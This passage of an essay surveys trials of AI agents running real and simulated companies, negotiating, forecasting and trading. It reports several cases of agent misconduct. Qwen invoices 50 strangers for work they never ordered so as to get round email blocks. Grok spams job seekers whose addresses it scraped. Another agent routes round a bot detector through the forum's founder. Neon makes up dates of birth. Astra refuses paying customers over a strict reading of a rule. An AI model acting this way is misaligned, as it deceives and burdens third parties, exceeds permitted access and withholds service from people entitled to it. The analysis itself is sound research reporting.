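*AutoVend* (2026) lists five other simulated shops, including a supermarket and a group of online stores that share a warehouse. In Chen and colleagues' more ambitious simulation, the agent starts a software company with $1 million and no customers, and runs it for 500 days. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large customers, while competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. Fixed formulas determine nearly all the results, so the agent can't make a profit through persuasion alone. It has to infer how satisfied its customers are from sales, cancellations and complaints.

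Sixteen models had three attempts each. Claude Fable 5 did best, with $12.6 million in its top attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with $11.3 million in one attempt but went bankrupt in the other two. Only one other model finished any attempt with more money than it started with. A simple program beat them all with $15.8 million. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its capacity to recent use.

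That comparison is too harsh on the models. Chen and colleagues found the winning program by trying many versions in the simulator and choosing the best, while the models had to run the company without practicing first, as a real manager would. The result still shows how much room there is for improvement, since the researchers loosely estimate that the best possible management would earn about $2.2 billion.

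The simulation was hard for reasons besides its long horizon. When Chen and colleagues shortened it to 50 days and told the models so, none of the models they tested finished with more than the $1 million they started with. Removing the competitors made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model they tested this way.

### Fifteen real companies

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, comes about as close as anything has to the firm run entirely by AI that Barak and Edelman imagined. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real companies, with $1,000 for each. They chose what to sell, built websites, bought advertising and dealt with real customers for 77 hours.

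In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each company had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email. The agents were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds, and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

All 15 companies lost money. In the table below, spending is each model's average loss plus its average revenue:

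| Model | Sales | Total revenue | Spending per company | Loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

Andon ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times in a trial meant to run without it. It turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour rule very strictly.

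Fable found some promising ideas. Most of its revenue came from people with an urgent need, such as builders who required an energy report for a permit and families who wanted printed programmes for a funeral the same day. The funeral company made two sales worth $338 but spent about $840, the largest loss of all 15 companies. The permit company came closer to breaking even, with $316 in revenue and about $450 in spending.

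Every sale came through Google's advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same number of clicks would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11 and, at the same average price, about $1,640 in revenue. Fable's total loss would have fallen from $1,013 to about $70, before the cost of filling the extra orders. So better websites or better-aimed adverts might have brought Fable close to breaking even. However, the 4% presumably includes many established businesses, which customers have more reason to trust than a two-day-old site.

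### What the ranking rewards

An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten every company in the trial. Andon says Astra worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, although 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon thinks Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data. The conclusion was still correct, since an agent told to maximise its profit over 77 hours should not start a project if it expects every project to lose money. But whoever named the contest "Make Me a Million" presumably wanted companies, so Astra's win is close to what Wiener called a victory on points.

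Money spent on a website or a reputation counts as a loss on the first day and may take months to earn back. The ranking also penalises long shots, which are how most business fortunes begin. Suppose one kind of company loses $200 in 99 cases out of 100 and makes $100,000 in the remaining one. It earns about $800 on average, so an investor with enough money should back as many as possible. In a trial of five such companies, there is a 95% chance that all five would lose $200 each and rank below an agent that did nothing.

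Five companies per model are also too few to separate the models reliably. Leaving out the funeral company reduces Fable's average loss from $203 to about $128, and the gap between Fable and Neon could easily be due to chance. The sales counts are clearer evidence. Fable made eleven of the twelve sales, at four different companies, so it was probably better than the other two models at finding customers under these rules. The simulated results were nearly the reverse, with an earlier Astra first and Fable 5.2 12th.

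### Eleven visitors

Bottleneck Labs ran two trials with fewer restrictions. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first, in which the model had 24 hours, $350 and an existing iPhone app with 61 users. The app gained five users and no new revenue. The headline puts the loss at $447, but the company's cash fell by only $99.50, so the rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

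The agent spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying adverts from Apple or Meta. Its virtual payment card didn't work because of a fault that Bottleneck Labs hadn't noticed. When a bot detector blocked it from a patients' forum, it persuaded the forum's founder to post the advert instead. The agent also made mistakes of its own. It didn't notice that the browser was using up the computer's memory, and it lost three hours to the resulting crash. It changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours and ended up giving it away. It also spent the $99.50 on hiring testers, through a campaign that in effect paid them to buy the app.

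Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a second trial, in which seven models each had $300 and 72 hours. They sent 2,797 emails, and their only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours straight. Grok collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them so many offers to rewrite their CVs that one of them started a thread to complain. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company would deliver those. The staff cancelled the invoices.

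The seven companies had 11 genuine visitors between them. Even if each visitor had a 4% chance of buying, as at a typical business, there would be a 64% chance of no sales. The trial is therefore almost no evidence of whether the products were any good. It also suggests that Andon's ban on contacting strangers did little to hold back its agents, at least if they would have contacted them as crudely as these agents did. People who start a business can often find their first customers among friends and former colleagues, which agents don't have.

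Running the models cost Bottleneck Labs about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on business. Andon hasn't published the equivalent figure for its 15 companies, and its loss figures don't include this cost.

### Shops with a door

In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend had a Claude model manage a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a steady supply of customers in the office, and people handled the stock, but it still lost money. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. After Anthropic introduced newer models and better tools for tracking costs, the shop mostly stopped losing money.

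In Project Vend, unlike in the short trials, people enjoyed trying to outwit the agent. They often succeeded by simple means, such as asking again for a discount. The early failures therefore came partly from poor judgment in dealing with people, even though the customers were colleagues and only snacks were at stake. The later improvement suggests that developers can fix much of this with routine controls, such as making the agent look up an item's cost before agreeing to a price.

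PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favourable early account of a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Unlike the three-day websites, the café had passing foot traffic. But busy weeks after an opening don't show that a café is profitable, and one run by an AI attracts curious visitors and reporters. Comparing it with an ordinary café opened next door on the same day with the same budget would have made the result much easier to judge.

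### Strategy, execution or access

GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 in the simulator and GPT-6.2 Astra's average loss of $89 in the real world are not directly comparable, because the models are different versions and the simulated year lasted more than a hundred times as long as the 77-hour real trial. In the original Vending-Bench, goods take a few days to arrive. If that is also true of its successor, the simulated Astra would probably have had less than its starting $500 after 77 hours too. The simulator also provides a machine where people want to buy drinks, while the real agents had to find something that strangers wanted and get their attention.

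The real trials removed easy simulation more completely than the other two conditions, because an agent couldn't go back and try a different advert. The rules were also much more open, since an agent could sell almost anything, subject to a few restrictions from Andon and those of each website. The objective stayed fixed, because the bank balance at the deadline decided the ranking. Nobody was trying to bankrupt the companies, so the trials test business skill better than they test strategy against an opponent.

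Andon's trial had no human contestants. Most people given $1,000 and 77 hours to start five companies at once would probably lose money too, so the losses don't show that the agents were worse than people. Epoch's tests of office work, such as Hong's, do include a human standard for comparison. Andon also has a commercial interest, since it ran the trial on Pion, its own platform for autonomous companies. The bad result is believable because Andon has little reason to exaggerate its agents' losses, but its judgment that models are getting close to running a profitable business deserves more caution.

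Lack of access explains much of the failure in Bottleneck Labs' trials, where agents couldn't buy adverts or pass bot detectors. It also affected Andon's trials, where sign-up forms asked for a date of birth, which an AI doesn't have. Neon twice made one up, and Fable refused to. Websites could quickly remove such obstacles by deciding to admit agents, even if the models didn't improve. They could also restrict access further, because every wave of unwanted email gives them another reason to keep agents out.

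Poor execution explains the crashed computer, the 40-hour sleep and perhaps Fable's low rate of sales. The evidence of poor strategy is weaker. Spending about $840 to earn $338 looks like a bad plan, but it might have been a reasonable test of a new market that happened to fail. Astra's caution was the best strategy for the way it was scored. To separate poor strategy from poor execution, someone could give agents and human managers similar established shops, with regular customers and working accounts, and compare their profits after a year. If the agents still did worse, missing passwords couldn't be the reason.

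## 2025–2026: agents bargaining, forecasting and trading

Many of the agents that tried to run businesses got stuck on sign-up forms, so those trials showed little about how agents deal with people. Other experiments gave agents a working account and a narrower job, such as haggling over a bicycle, predicting an election or trading with real money.

### A broken bicycle for $65

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to sell, what to buy and how to bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and the agents haggled on the company's messaging system without further help. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already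 owned. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, each person's agent had an even chance of being Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

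The owners barely noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If they had no real preference, a split at least that favourable to Opus would still occur by chance about 17% of the time. These results fit Yudkowsky's suspicion that people facing a much better planner might not know they were losing, although few people would check a $12 purchase very carefully.

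A gain of 12% is modest for such a large difference between models. One reason may be that either side can walk away. If a seller will accept anything above $15 and a buyer will pay up to $25, a brilliant seller can raise the price from $20 to nearly $25, but not to $40. To get more, she has to change the buyer's beliefs or alternatives, for example by fixing prices with other sellers, as Claude did in Vending-Bench.

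Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in Anthropic's experiment. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Vaccaro and colleagues' *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition, run from MIT, in which entrants wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with one another. A language model scored the instructions for warmth and dominance. In this competition, warmer agents did reach deals more often, and more dominant ones claimed more of the value in the deals they reached. These are correlations, so warm instructions may just have been better written. The entrants had also written their instructions to win a contest, whereas Anthropic's employees mentioned style in a short interview that had to cover other topics too.

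Neither experiment had an agent bargain with a person. That matters because agents fall for tricks that people don't, such as the fake administrator's command that swayed some models in Diplomacy. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market for studying such weaknesses, with invented customers and businesses. Agents in Anthropic's market traded real goods and met little hostility, but Anthropic expects more trouble once companies have a reason to hide instructions in their messages. Cicero was only about half as persuasive as a human player when the other players were wary of programs, and these two markets give no evidence that newer agents would do better.

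The bargaining was also bounded, though less tightly than a game. Each agent had a budget, a list of goods and a week to bargain, and it couldn't find out halfway through that its owner wanted something else. But it could propose almost anything. One agent offered a free day with its owner's dog, and another accepted.

### Scoring a forecast

Barak and Edelman's argument about long horizons depends on how well anyone can predict events, and researchers have tested that more thoroughly than bargaining. They usually use the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probabilities:

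B = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gives an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a tariff will end by June scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) shows why counting correct forecasts isn't enough. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both expect it to happen, so both are right 60% of the time. But Alice's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, while Bob's is 0.4, because he gets the maximum penalty of 1 whenever he is wrong.

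Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. If a type of event happens one time in ten, someone who always forecasts 10% will average 0.09, which looks far better than the score for Alice's perfect forecast. Comparing forecasters who answered different questions therefore requires adjusting for difficulty.

### Level with superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest from data series such as share prices. In *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best model 0.122 (lower is better), even though that model could see the crowd's forecasts on the market questions.

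By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first among AI systems. It scored below the superforecasters overall, but if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a shortfall at least that large about 41% of the time. It ranked above them on market questions.

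The human data in this comparison are weak. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions, so the result depends on how the comparison adjusts for difficulty. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that AI systems that keep improving have matched a single past measurement of human performance. The firm has an obvious commercial interest, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

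A model can also do well on market questions by repeating the market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that when GPT-4.5 received market forecasts, its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of ForecastBench's forecasters did worse than they would have by copying the market price they were given. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none beat the price. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

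Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a fairer contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as the bots at the same time and the bots can't see their answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the bot team, where zero means equal performance and a negative number means that the people did better:

| Season | Bot team's score |
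|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the bots and the professionals was no smaller in mid-2025 than in 2024, then almost closed within a year. The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero. Metaculus gives the spring result a margin of error of about 3.6 points on 99 questions, so narrowing it to one point would take roughly 1,300. Individual people still held the top four places in summer, but that was fewer than in spring, when nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

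Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 in summer. Many of them were poor forecasters, but systematic errors may also have contributed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that using models instead of people replaces scattered individual errors with systematic ones, which averaging doesn't remove.

Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats top humans at traditional forecasting questions. A bot led the Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026 and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. But in the summer comparison with professionals, the bots were still not ahead.

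### Does the edge fade with distance?

If Barak and Edelman are right, a sophisticated forecaster's advantage over a simple rule should shrink as the event gets further away. In Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, models forecast prediction-market events at several dates before the outcome. The models' and the market's forecasts both improve as the event approaches, but some models beat the market price at longer horizons, while the market does better close to the event. This is the reverse of the predicted pattern, though the comparison is with a market rather than a simple rule.

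This is probably because traders react very quickly to late news, while the models work from a fixed set of articles. Long before the event, there is less news to react to, and perhaps fewer people are watching the price. The result isn't really evidence against Barak and Edelman, because the market isn't a simple rule and the forecasts cover far shorter periods than the years they had in mind.

By contrast, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, avoided human-like biases when predicting a random series one step ahead but showed them at longer horizons of up to five steps. In such a series, a fixed share of any departure from the average survives each step. If the share is half, a value 8 above average should lead to a forecast of 4 above for the next step, but only 0.25 above for five steps ahead. Newer models may not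 show the same biases.

ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but its ten-year questions from 2024 can't be scored until 2034. Good Judgment points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term, so nobody knows whether AI forecasts better than people five years ahead. A tie would be hard to interpret, because at that distance both may know little more than how often such events usually happen.

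### Questions somebody else wrote

A trade minister who is considering raising tariffs wants to know whether a rival would respond by raising its own. Alexander says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions like this about a year before he wrote, and that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasting questions. The experts he spoke to thought that AI had improved but was still behind the top superforecasters.

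Even a correct answer to a conditional question may be bad advice. If voters tend to throw out a government during a recession, a change of government will often precede a bad year for the economy without causing it. To measure the effect of a decision, you need to know what would have happened otherwise. To study whether AI can predict the effects of real decisions, the institute is therefore testing models on Freeciv, a free relative of the game Civilization, in which researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing.

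Forecasters also have trouble when the future stops resembling the past. Alexander mentions that in summer 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, within the year. AI did solve one, which gave that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. One miss proves little about 5% forecasts, but he says forecasters underestimate AI progress every year.

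All these contests supply the question, a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. Good Judgment says that no benchmark tests deciding what to ask, and that models are still poor at it. The Civilization agent that never checked on French culture had the same problem. Contest forecasts also don't affect the events they predict, whereas a rival who learns what a ministry expects may change its plans.

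### Real money

Traders have opponents, since somebody has to take the other side of every trade. In Alpha Arena, organised by the company Nof1, six models each received $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies under the same instructions for just over a fortnight in autumn 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
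|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Luck could easily explain the winner's gain. Suppose a trader without skill breaks even on average, but borrows so much that her two-week returns have a standard deviation of 40%. She has a 29% chance of matching or beating Qwen's 22% gain. Among six such traders acting independently, the chance that at least one gains that much is 87%.

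The losses are harder to put down to luck. On the same assumptions, four of the six models would lose 42% or more in only about one contest in 180. But the models traded in the same market during the same two weeks, so the four losses may have come from one shared mistake.

*Prediction Arena* (2026) reports a longer trial on prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens. Six models traded with real money on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, for 57 days from January to March 2026. All six lost money on Kalshi, by between 16.0% and 30.8%, but on Polymarket they lost only 1.1% on average. The gap suggests that results depend heavily on which contracts are on offer and how the models trade them, as well as on how well they forecast.

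One Grok model won 71.4% of its settled positions on Polymarket, but that doesn't show that it made money. A trader who pays 80 cents for each $1 contract and wins 71.4% of the time loses almost nine cents per contract on average. A newer Gemini model gained 6% on Polymarket, but over only three days.

AI can match superforecasters and still lose money trading. One reason is that the models here were older than the best forecasting systems of summer 2026. A more general reason is that a trader makes money only by being more accurate than the price, and she trades only when she disagrees with it. If the price is usually the better forecast, most of her disagreements are her own mistakes. She pays fees to act on them, and loses more whenever the person on the other side knows something she doesn't.

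Trading results may understate how useful AI forecasts would be in a conflict. A market price combines the knowledge of many people, each with money at stake, while a government in a trade dispute only has to predict better than one rival ministry, which may be badly informed or unwilling to hear bad news. But trading is simpler in other ways. A trader can't be double-crossed by an ally and can do little besides buy, sell or wait. Each trading contest also has an agreed price, a closing date and one measure of success.

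### A contest nobody has run

In all of these experiments, someone other than the participants decided what counted as success. A closer test of strategy would run for a year or more and give people and agents equal resources, including money, bank accounts, legal help and a few useful contacts. There would be teams of people, teams of agents, and teams of people with AI advisers, as in Barak and Edelman's imaginary firm. They would compete over something with many possible prizes, such as the redevelopment of a town centre. They could form alliances, bring in outsiders, and abandon their original aim if they found a better one. Nobody seems to have published a test like this.

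The contest would be hard to judge, because a score fixed in advance would set the teams' goals for them, but without one every team could claim to have won. The organisers could ask each team to record its aims and explain any changes as it makes them, so that no team can redefine failure as success on the last day. At the end, they could ask each team which other team it would most like to swap places with.

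The models would also be out of date before the contest finished. A year-long trial that began when Claude was selling bicycles at Anthropic would have ended this month, and its results would be for Opus 4.5.
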